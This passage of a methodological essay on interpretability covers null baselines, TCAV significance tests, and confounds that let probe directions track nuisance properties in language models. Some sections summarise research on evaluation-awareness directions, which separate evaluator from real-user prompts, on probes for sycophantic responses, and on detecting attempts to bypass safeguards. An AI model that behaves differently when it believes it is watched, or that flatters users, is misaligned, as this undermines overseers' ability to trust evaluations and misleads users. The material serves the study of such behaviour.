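Another replication, *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), comes from a search-marketing agency and is less thorough. The agency tested 11 layers of a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B and found a valence axis at all of them. It describes the second axis as running from hostile to tranquil emotions and concludes that this is not arousal. The disagreement with Hollowell may be partly about naming, since "serene" and "nostalgic" lie at the low end of the second axis in both studies, and Hollowell's high end includes "outraged"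 and "indignant". The agency doesn't report how its second axis correlates with human arousal ratings, which would show how much it differs from Hollowell's.

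## What would a meaningless direction score?

Hollowell compared the emotion axes with 5,000 random reassignments of the ratings, because a correlation means little until we know how large it could be by chance. The same is true of separation, because a direction unrelated to the concept can have an AUROC well away from 0.5, and as high as 1 on the examples used to compute it.

### Any labels can be separated

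In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways of labelling N points that a flat boundary can separate. If the points are in general position (in a plane, no three on a line), the number in d dimensions is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the four corners of a square this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two failures give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ᴺ, which is every labelling.

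With 200 examples in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate all 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) possible labellings. One of these labellings divides texts with an odd number of letters from texts with an even number. Even with 8,194 examples, a flat boundary could still separate half of the possible labellings.

The difference of means can also separate random labels on the examples used to compute it, even though it isn't designed to separate anything. If 100 randomly labelled examples per label scatter equally in all 4,096 dimensions, d along the difference of means is about √(2 × 4096 / 100), or 9, on those examples and about zero on new ones. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly in far fewer dimensions.

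### Chance on new examples

Held-out examples remove this advantage, but luck still plays a part. If a researcher fixes the direction in advance and the labels are unrelated to the scores, the AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

for n positives and m negatives. With 100 of each this is about 0.04, so a meaningless direction will usually fall between 0.42 and 0.58. With 12 of each it is about 0.12, and the usual range is 0.26 to 0.74. With the 36 positives and two near misses that Balasubramanian and Feizi had for some concepts, it is 0.21. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Ten rewrites of one text carry less information than ten separate texts, so the true spread can be wider.

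### The best of many layers

Reporting only the best layer's score inflates AUROC, just as it inflates d, even when the direction is meaningless. The best AUROC of a meaningless direction across 30 independent layers would average 0.58 with 100 examples of each kind and 0.75 with 12 of each. Real layers are not independent, so the increase is smaller, but researchers can measure it.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) took probes that predict whether medical answers are correct and retrained them on shuffled labels. Their AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, which looks like chance, but at the best layer it reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. The probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, a smaller improvement over shuffled labels than the comparison with 0.488 suggests.

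A null built from maxima corrects for this choice. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested a truth direction in a small language model on 45 pairs of sentences, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The best of 29 layers had a held-out AUROC of 0.938. Vicidomini then randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs, reran everything including the search over layers, and recorded the new maximum. After 200 repetitions, the maxima averaged 0.588 and 95% of them were below 0.664. The p-value, which estimates how often chance alone would do as well, is

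p = (1 + number of null maxima at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of repetitions).

None of the 200 null maxima reached 0.938, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest value that 200 repetitions can give. A mixed set of 250 harder pairs had the same p-value with an AUROC of only 0.638, because more pairs make the null narrower. A low p-value therefore shows that a direction does better than chance, but doesn't measure how well it separates the examples.

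### Random directions

Another common check is to score the same examples along random directions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used it to test directions meant to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary use. They computed a difference of means at each layer from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then scored 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 from real chatbot conversations. In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. Random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer.

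The control supports the conclusion that an arbitrary direction would not separate these prompts, which is weaker than Heidari and colleagues' conclusion that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. The two sources also differ in topic, style and length, and a direction that tracked length could beat random directions too. Matching the 16 pairs makes such differences a less likely explanation, but the random directions provide no evidence against it. The 0.7 is also the best score from many layers, while the control gives one result per layer. With 100 prompts of each kind, searching 60 independent layers would raise a meaningless direction's best score to only about 0.6, so picking the best layer probably doesn't explain the result.

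The average AUROC over random directions is always 0.5, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The average is therefore uninformative, and the spread of the scores matters instead. The spread was narrow in the evaluation study, but it can be very wide.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, changed a year in each of 176 biographies and had a language model split them into single claims and correct any mistakes. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Yen scored these claims with a probe trained on other data in which a text contradicted what the model had learned. At layer 28, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, above the range of 0.09 to 0.91 that covered the middle 95% of random directions. At layer 19, its AUROC was 0.91, but the range for random directions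 extended to 0.92, so a random direction could have done as well by chance.

The formula for random labels gives a standard deviation of only 0.05 for 108 and 62 examples, so sampling luck can't explain this spread. The two groups must really differ along many directions. Let D be the distance between the groups' average activations, and R the typical distance of an example from its own group's average. If scores are roughly normal, d along a random direction has a standard deviation of about D/R. Yen's range implies that D and R are about equal. If the groups instead differed by three standard deviations along one of 2,880 equally variable dimensions, D/R would be 0.06 and most random directions would score between 0.47 and 0.53.

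Yen then corrected the p-values for testing 21 layers. Beating random directions is a minimal requirement, but the probe met it only at layer 28, the last one, despite high AUROCs at many other layers. Even this result depended on how Yen drew the random directions. When they followed the pattern of variation in the claims' activations, no layer was significant.

A random direction can score well above 0.5 even when the layer is chosen on separate validation examples. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) passed random directions through its own procedure, which keeps whichever of 17 layers scores best on validation data, and their AUROC averaged 0.714. If the groups differ along a random direction, it will separate both the validation and the test examples. The paper therefore compares its detector's AUROC of 0.952 with that average instead of 0.5.

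### What each null rules out

Random directions are one of several null baselines in use. These baselines randomize different things, so they can rule out different explanations for a direction's score.

| Null | What is random | What it helps rule out | What can still beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The direction | That almost any direction separates the groups | A direction for any property that differs between the groups |
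| Shuffled labels | Which examples count as positive | Overfitting and small samples, and the choice of layer if the search is repeated | Any real difference between positives and negatives |
| Labels shuffled within matched groups | Which examples count as positive within each group | The same, and the property used for matching | Properties that still differ within the groups |
| Random concept sets | Which inputs serve as examples of the concept | Directions that the method finds in any collection of inputs | Anything the real examples have in common |
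| Control tasks | One arbitrary label per word or position | A probe that memorises labels | Any pattern that carries over to new words or positions |
| Untrained network | The network's weights | Information that random layers preserve from the input | Anything the network learned, including a nuisance |

A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. When Yen kept the probe fixed and shuffled the labels of the claims, none of 2,000 shuffles gave a maximum score across layers as high as the real labels did. So the two kinds of claim do differ along the probe's direction, but they also differ along a great many other directions, which is why the comparison with random directions gave such a different result.

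A shuffle may also leave some of the real signal. If 55 of 100 pairs keep their labels and 45 are swapped, the difference of means still contains a tenth of the original difference. On correctly labelled test examples, this remainder can separate the classes in the right order or in reverse, and choosing the best layer favours layers where the order is right.

Shuffling labels within groups is useful when a known nuisance variable predicts the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions were labelled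 successes. All 50 probes at the layers studied had a higher AUROC than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline for how well a probe can score by memorising words. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "river" might always be labelled a verb. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

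In their experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. Probes on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate as probes on a random representation, but much more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so context doesn't help predict the label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. A high control score may therefore partly reflect how easy the network makes it to identify individual words, not just how well the probe memorises.

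A control task for concept directions is most useful when training and test examples share something that a probe could memorise, such as a template or a topic. A researcher could give each topic a random label and check whether the probe learns these labels. If no topic appears in both sets, labels memorised in training don't help on the test set, so the expected AUROC is 0.5.

Probing an untrained network is a check on the network rather than the probe, because it shows what score is possible without training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network is a mild example, since a probe could read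 the digit from it. Random layers preserve much of their input, so if positive and negative examples use different words, a probe may separate them before any training. Baselines computed from the text alone test more directly whether the words are enough to separate the examples.

Sometimes the design of the examples guarantees a chance score at some point in the network. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there. Before the first layer, that activation is identical for true and false sentences, so the AUROC must be 0.5. Without the full stop, the AUROC at that point averaged 0.534 across six models, because the last token was then the word that made the sentence true or false.

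### TCAV, the first significance test

Kim and colleagues introduced significance testing for concept directions with their method TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV measures whether moving along a direction for "striped" would make the network more confident that a picture shows a zebra. This is different from measuring separation, because a direction could separate striped pictures from plain ones perfectly and have no effect on that prediction.

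For a picture x with activation h(x), let g be the part of the network that turns the activation into a score for "zebra". The sensitivity to a concept vector v is

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇g lists how fast the zebra score rises with each coordinate of the activation. If S(x) is positive, a small step along v raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive S(x), so it is 0.9 if 90 of 100 pictures have one.

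A classifier will return a vector even for a random set of pictures, so Kim and colleagues saw that TCAV could produce meaningless results. They therefore trained each concept vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set of negatives each time. They then used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain, and discarded concepts that failed.

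In two well-known image classifiers, the method linked stripes with zebras and red with fire engines. It also linked women with aprons, which suggests a bias in the network. At one layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the significance test removed that result.

They also ran an experiment in which they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and made the captions wrong at a different rate for each network. They then estimated what each network relied on by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers the networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores followed both patterns, which is good evidence that they can track what a network uses when the alternatives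 are as distinct as a picture and a caption.

### Why the t-test is too easy to pass

The t-test treats 0.5 as the score of a meaningless concept. Random vectors do score 0.5 on average, but a single one can score far from it. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so any given vector raises the zebra score for all of them or for none. Even a random vector then scores exactly 1 or 0. This is nearly the case for layers close to the output.

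The 500 runs also share the same concept pictures and change only the negatives, so they are not independent tests. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.0045, and the effect is highly significant in a t-test. More runs make this problem worse, because they measure one particular vector's average score more precisely without showing how far the scores of other, meaningless vectors are from 0.5.

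Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that the t-test understates how much meaningless vectors vary. They proposed instead a permutation test that repeatedly shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, trains a new vector and computes its score to build the null distribution. They also replaced the gradient with a step along the vector and measured how much the predicted probability changed.

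They tried both methods on pairs that should be unrelated, such as texture and great white sharks. The table shows how often each combination indicated an effect for these pairs, before any correction for testing several layers.

| Null | With an actual step | With TCAV's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test against 0.5 | 93% | 100% |

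Shuffled labels were the strictest null with either measure. With the step measure, using random directions as the null gave about three times as many false results as using shuffled labels. But with the permutation test alone, TCAV still reported an effect in 60% of cases. After correction for multiple tests, the new method had no false positives. These figures assume that the network doesn't use texture to recognise sharks, which Pfau and colleagues could not verify.

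### Scores that don't settle down

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much results change when a researcher draws different random negatives. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of negatives grows. They found the same pattern in experiments on images, tables and text. But the variance of the TCAV score often levelled off.

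TCAV counts only signs, so if a picture's true sensitivity is zero, its estimate is positive about half the time, however precise the estimate becomes. All the pictures share one vector, so many of these borderline cases can change sign together and move the whole score. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the negatives among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For a stable direction, it is better to use as many negatives as possible in one run, preferably with the difference of means.

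Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue in *α-TCAV* against dividing the examples between runs. If a picture's estimated sensitivity averages two standard errors above zero when all the examples are used in one run, the estimate will be positive 98% of the time. If the researcher divides the examples into ten runs, each estimate is noisier and will be positive only 74% of the time. The average score is more stable but closer to 0.5, which makes a clear effect look weak.

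Their alternative keeps all the examples together and replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A sensitivity near zero counts as about a half, and α sets how sharply the function rises. One choice of α gives the same average score as dividing the examples, with about a third less variance. Another makes each picture's score equal to the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for either sign.

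The second choice is easier to interpret, but it does not make neutral concepts score close to 0.5. If the true sensitivity is zero, the score for a picture is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even with more examples, so one neutral case in 20 will score above 0.95.

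## Does the direction track the concept or something correlated with it?

A direction can outperform random directions and shuffled labels by tracking a property other than the concept. For example, restaurant reviews that praise the service tend to praise the food too, so a direction for good food will separate good service from bad far better than chance. If the target concept is good service, good food is a nuisance, meaning a distinct property that may be correlated with the target.

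### Why separation can't settle the question

Klein's restaurant example compared the scores T and T + 0.5N. The same argument works for any concept T and nuisance N (each 1 if present and 0 if absent), and for other weights than 0.5:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + aN, with 0 < a < 1

Under s₂, every positive scores at least 1 and every negative at most a, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But if an edit changes only N from 0 to 1, s₂ rises by a and s₁ stays the same.

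Looking at the positives alone distinguishes the scores, because s₂ perfectly separates positives with the nuisance N from those without it, while s₁ gives them all the same value.

Real scores are noisy, so it also helps to compare positives that lack the nuisance with negatives that have it. Under s₂ the gap between these groups is only 1 − a, compared with 1 + a when the positives have the nuisance and the negatives lack it, and noise causes more errors when the gap is smaller. An ordinary test set contains few such pairs, however. If 90% of positives have the nuisance and 90% of negatives lack it, these pairs make up 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all positive-negative pairs, so a direction that gets every one of them wrong loses only 0.01 of AUROC.

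### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. Depressed people are often anxious too, so a depression questionnaire may partly measure anxiety. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Evidence is convergent if different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant if measures of different traits agree much less.

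For concept directions, Klein counts it as convergent evidence if the score moves when someone edits the target concept, and as discriminant evidence if the score doesn't depend on the nuisance when the target stays fixed. The target has to stay fixed because two scores can be correlated without either being wrong. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, even perfect measures of food and service would be correlated.

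### Klein's experiment

Klein's study covers four combinations of target and nuisance. In each, it tests directions on edits that are meant to change only the nuisance.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Source of the edits | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | People | 86 of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Language model | 1,451 of 1,561 |
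| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" | Language model | 834 of 1,427 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person, such as "I" | Language model | 736 of 1,083 |

In the biographies, for example, the edits swap the person's pronouns, first name and gendered nouns. Two language models judged each pair of texts without being told which was the edit. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found that the target had stayed the same, the nuisance had changed, and the text still read well. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check whether the nuisance had changed.

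The directions come from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with activations averaged over the tokens at each of seven layers. At each layer, Klein computed one direction from the difference of means, five from logistic regression with different configurations, and four from partial least squares (which finds directions that covary with the label), also with different configurations. This gave 70 directions per model in each setting.

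Klein also controlled how strongly the nuisance predicted the target by choosing which texts to train on. A fraction ρ of the positives had the nuisance, and the same fraction of the negatives lacked it. At ρ = 0.5 the nuisance and the target are unrelated, and at ρ = 0.9 they usually occur together. Klein then computed five measures for each direction.

| Measure | How to compute it | Ideal result |
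|---|---|---|
| Decodability | AUROC for the target, with the same ρ as in training | 1 |
| Leakage | AUROC for the nuisance among positives alone and negatives alone, as an average distance from 0.5 | 0 |
| Conflict | AUROC for the target, using only positives without the nuisance and negatives with it | 1 |
| Nuisance sensitivity | Average change in score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the average scores of positives and negatives | 0 |
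| Target sensitivity | The same for edits that flip only the target (restaurant reviews only) | 1 |

The gap in the last two rows is calculated from texts in which target and nuisance are unrelated. For the score s₂ = T + aN, nuisance sensitivity is exactly a. A change counts as positive if it goes towards the nuisance value that accompanied the concept in training. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much rewording alone moves a score. These edits typically shifted the score by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap.

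### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

At ρ = 0.9, many directions had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best direction's (the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 0.01 of zero), but their nuisance sensitivity varied widely.

| Target and nuisance | Equivalent directions, Qwen | Sensitivity, Qwen | Equivalent directions, Gemma | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
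| Service and food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Opinion and negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Opinion and first person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |

At a sensitivity of 0.83, rewriting only what a review says about the food moves its "service" score 83% of the way from one class to the other. Convergent evidence would not have revealed this problem, because every direction within 0.01 of the best AUROC responded to edits about the service about as strongly as it should, with target sensitivities from 0.84 to 1.19. The problem did show up in the conflict measure, which uses reviews in which food and service disagree. On Qwen, the best service direction had an ordinary AUROC of 0.966, but the directions within 0.01 of that AUROC scored only 0.44 to 0.69 on these reviews.

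A higher AUROC does not reliably indicate lower sensitivity either. The rank correlation between the two was −0.61 for the restaurant reviews on Gemma, so the more accurate directions depended less on the food. For the biographies on Gemma, it was +0.38. Almost all the biography directions were equally accurate, so their ranking by AUROC reflects tiny differences, and accuracy was no use for choosing among them.

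The Amazon reviews show that the sensitivity comes mainly from the training examples. When Klein gave both nuisances the same correlation with the target, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Negation should have had the larger effect if directions absorbed whatever usually accompanies a negative opinion, because in natural reviews it appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). With ρ = 0.5, the sensitivity of the most accurate directions fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon nuisances, and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for the restaurant reviews on Qwen.

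The exact values depend on the quality of the edits. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted edits and judged 12 to 22% of the negation edits wrong, often because the new wording changed the strength of the opinion. On the restaurant reviews, using all the human edits instead of only the accepted ones raised the range for Qwen's most accurate directions from 0.46–0.89 to 0.61–1.15. The ranking of the directions barely changed, so it is more certain than the size of the effect.

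### Why probes absorb a nuisance they don't need

A probe may use the nuisance even when the concept alone is enough to classify every example. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Suppose the first coordinate carries the concept and the second carries the nuisance. The positives nearest the boundary are at (1, 0.5) and the nearest negatives are at (−1, −0.5). The direction (1, 0) classifies them all correctly with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 0.5), scaled to length one, has a margin of 1.25/1.118, or about 1.12, so maximising the margin yields this direction.

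Only the examples nearest the boundary need to have this correlation. A positive example at (3, −0.5) has the opposite nuisance value but is still far from the boundary along the tilted direction. The result also matters for logistic regression because, without regularisation, it approaches the same solution when a flat boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, as it usually can in activation space.

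Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe works when trained without any examples of its concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, they first trained a probe on an image classifier's activations for 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They ran this probe on more pictures without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly marked as positive. Then they trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives. On new pictures with and without the object, the second probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for chance.

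The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between sinks and toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object. Their procedure probably exaggerates this effect, because they selected the false positives for scoring high along the first direction. The second direction would therefore point partly the same way even if the first probe's errors were random. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without any true examples of the concept.

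### Choosing a less sensitive direction

The usual rule for choosing a direction is to pick the layer and method with the highest AUROC on development texts, which are separate from the training and test texts. Klein's remedy is instead to pick the highest conflict AUROC, which requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts.

Klein also added probes trained after erasing the nuisance from the activations. This method computes the average difference the nuisance makes to the activations, once among the positives and once among the negatives, and removes both directions before training the probe. The table gives the nuisance sensitivity of the chosen direction at ρ = 0.9, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

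| Target and nuisance | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Opinion and negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

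The new rule lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, and by at most 0.007 with the erased probes. It shouldn't be the only check, because a score that tracked only the absence of the nuisance would also have a perfect conflict AUROC. The rule protects only against nuisances that somebody has named and labelled. Klein therefore recommends that anyone who claims a direction measures a concept list the plausible nuisances and report a test for each.

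### Text-only baselines

Vocabulary is a plausible confounder in almost any set of texts. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used nearly the same words but meant something else. At every depth in the models, the original sentence's activation was sometimes closer to that of the sentence with similar words than to that of the paraphrase. This was less common in later layers, but it happened even in models trained specifically to represent meaning.

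A text-only baseline classifies the same examples without the network's activations, which shows how well such cues alone predict the labels. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical baseline for prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, with lower weights for words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), and logistic regression learns to predict the label from the list. The study also tried word pairs, short character sequences, and prompt length alone, and compared its probes with whichever baseline did best. The best baseline is the right comparison because a weak one makes any probe look good.

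Word-count baselines often score nearly as well as the probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for responses that flatter users or defer to their views. On responses from Gemma-3-12B, the word-count baselines reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama-3.1-8B they reached 0.84 to 0.88, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word-count baselines reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because both contain distinctive words. They did less well on sentiment, which can depend on combinations such as "not bad".

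*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that word counts predicted the grade of evidence for a medical claim better than activations did, and that adding the activations to the word counts didn't improve the prediction in any of 22 models. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that probes for steps in a model's reasoning did better than word counts overall, but word counts did slightly better for the step of breaking a problem into parts, which models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

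If a word-count baseline does as well as the probe, the examples provide no evidence that the direction tracks more than words. The direction may still track more, and examples with less revealing vocabulary might show it. If the probe does better, it picks up something in the activations that word counts miss, but this could be a nuisance such as word order or general sentiment. The network computes its activations from the text, so a good enough text classifier could recover anything they contain. The sycophancy study therefore goes too far when it describes the probes' advantage as structure that cannot be recovered from the text alone. A fair comparison also requires the same number of labelled texts for the baseline and the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word counts scored 0.836 for toxicity with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000.

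### Queries written to mislead

A better way to separate a concept from its vocabulary is to write examples in which the words suggest the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, did this for what a user's request requires of an AI system with access to tools. They labelled each query for three properties:

- whether the answer needs information from an outside source
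- whether it needs processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison
- whether the request would change something, such as making a booking

They trained linear probes on 1,600 queries, reading the last token before the model's reply, and used validation queries to choose the layer for each property. The baselines used word counts, word counts combined with character sequences, and sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network produces to represent a sentence's meaning. On 920 ordinary test queries, the probes got all three properties right 92.5 to 94.8% of the time across four models, compared with 83.3 to 86.0% for the baselines.

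Choo and colleagues then tested 220 misleading queries, each aimed at one property. One states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The query already contains the answer, though the report's title suggests looking up live inventory. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on the queries aimed at each property, with the best of the three baselines in each column.

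| | Outside source | Processing | Change | All three properties right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only baseline | 64.9% | 55.7% | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| Probe | 72.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% | 60.5% |

In the other three models, the probes got all three properties right 58.2 to 62.3% of the time. They beat the best baseline by 6.5 to 8.8 percentage points on the ordinary queries and by 19.5 to 23.6 points on the misleading ones. If the probes had tracked only vocabulary, their lead should have been smaller on the misleading ones.

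This is good evidence that the directions encode more than vocabulary, but misleading wording still affected them. On Llama, the probes' accuracy for all three properties fell by about 34 points from the ordinary queries to the misleading ones. The advantage was smallest for outside sources, at about eight points, or six of the 77 queries. The misleading queries also came from one language model and passed a check by another, so they may contain regularities of their own.

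Choo and colleagues also showed the models four examples and asked them to classify the ordinary queries in words. The models got all three properties right only 54 to 69% of the time. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models have information they don't express. But the comparison with the probes is uneven, because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples.

Context can also give activations an advantage over text-only baselines. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to predict which steps of its mathematical reasoning it could leave out and still reach the right answer. The probes were at least 80% accurate, better than word counts, sentence embeddings and a separate language model fine-tuned for the task. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when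 the model processed each step without the problem and the earlier steps. Much of the advantage therefore came from that context. These probes were small neural networks, so the result doesn't show that a single direction carries the information.

### Overlap in the model itself

A direction can respond to a nuisance property because that property is correlated with the concept in the training examples, and choosing other examples can remove the correlation. This can also happen because the model represents the concept and the nuisance property in similar directions, in which case balanced examples may not be enough.

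Klein illustrates the difference with artificial activations of the form Tu + Nv + noise, where u and v are unit vectors for the target and the nuisance. The difference of means is then, apart from noise, u + (2ρ − 1)v. Dividing its dot product with v by its dot product with u gives the nuisance sensitivity:

(c + u · v) / (1 + c(u · v)), where c = 2ρ − 1

If u and v are at right angles, the sensitivity equals c, which is 0.8 when ρ = 0.9; Klein measured about 0.75. If the examples are balanced, c is 0 and the sensitivity equals u · v, the cosine between the two directions. In Klein's simulation, increasing the overlap between u and v raised the sensitivity by more than 0.8 but changed the AUROC of the standard methods by at most 0.03. Separation is therefore a poor measure of overlap in the model, as it is of correlation in the examples.

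The restaurant reviews probably contain such an overlap. The directions for service and food had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so the model's activations change in similar ways for the two opinions, perhaps because both partly reflect general approval. This explains why some sensitivity to food remained after Klein balanced the examples. A logistic probe can still measure the opinion of the service separately by tilting its direction away from the one for food. On the balanced reviews, its sensitivity to food was only 0.13 in Qwen and zero in Gemma.

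### Logical validity and plausibility

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studies an overlap between validity and plausibility that also appears in models' answers. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. Like people, language models tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable.

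Bertolazzi and colleagues used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Each logical form appeared equally often with true and false conclusions, so validity and plausibility were unrelated. They measured the bias, or content effect, as the average gain in accuracy when plausibility and validity agree. It is 0 if plausibility has no influence on the answers and 1 if it determines them. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning first, it recognised all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones, and its content effect was 0.348. Reasoning step by step reduced the effect to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, it reduced the effect from 0.213 to 0.014.

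They then computed a validity direction from the syllogisms and a plausibility direction from single statements, each as a difference of means, using the late layers where adding the vectors could change the model's answers. The cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. As controls, they compared the validity direction with directions for harmlessness and for whether one term is a broader category than another. Those cosines were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility isn't just a result of using two-way classification tasks.

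Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the syllogisms by the model's answers rather than the correct labels, because they wanted to study what the model treats as valid. This weakens the design because the answers are biased towards plausible conclusions, which restores the correlation between validity and plausibility that the balanced examples had removed. The reported accuracies imply that about 70% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. A difference of means between these groups must have a plausibility component, even if the model represents validity and plausibility separately.

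The results with step-by-step reasoning largely rebut this objection. In those results, Qwen3-14B's answers were almost unbiased, so the two groups contained nearly equal shares of plausible conclusions, but the cosine was still at least 0.48. A harder explanation to rule out is that the overlap reflects the similar meanings of "valid" and "true" more than a confusion between the judgements. The activations come from the token just before the answer, where the model is about to produce one of these words.

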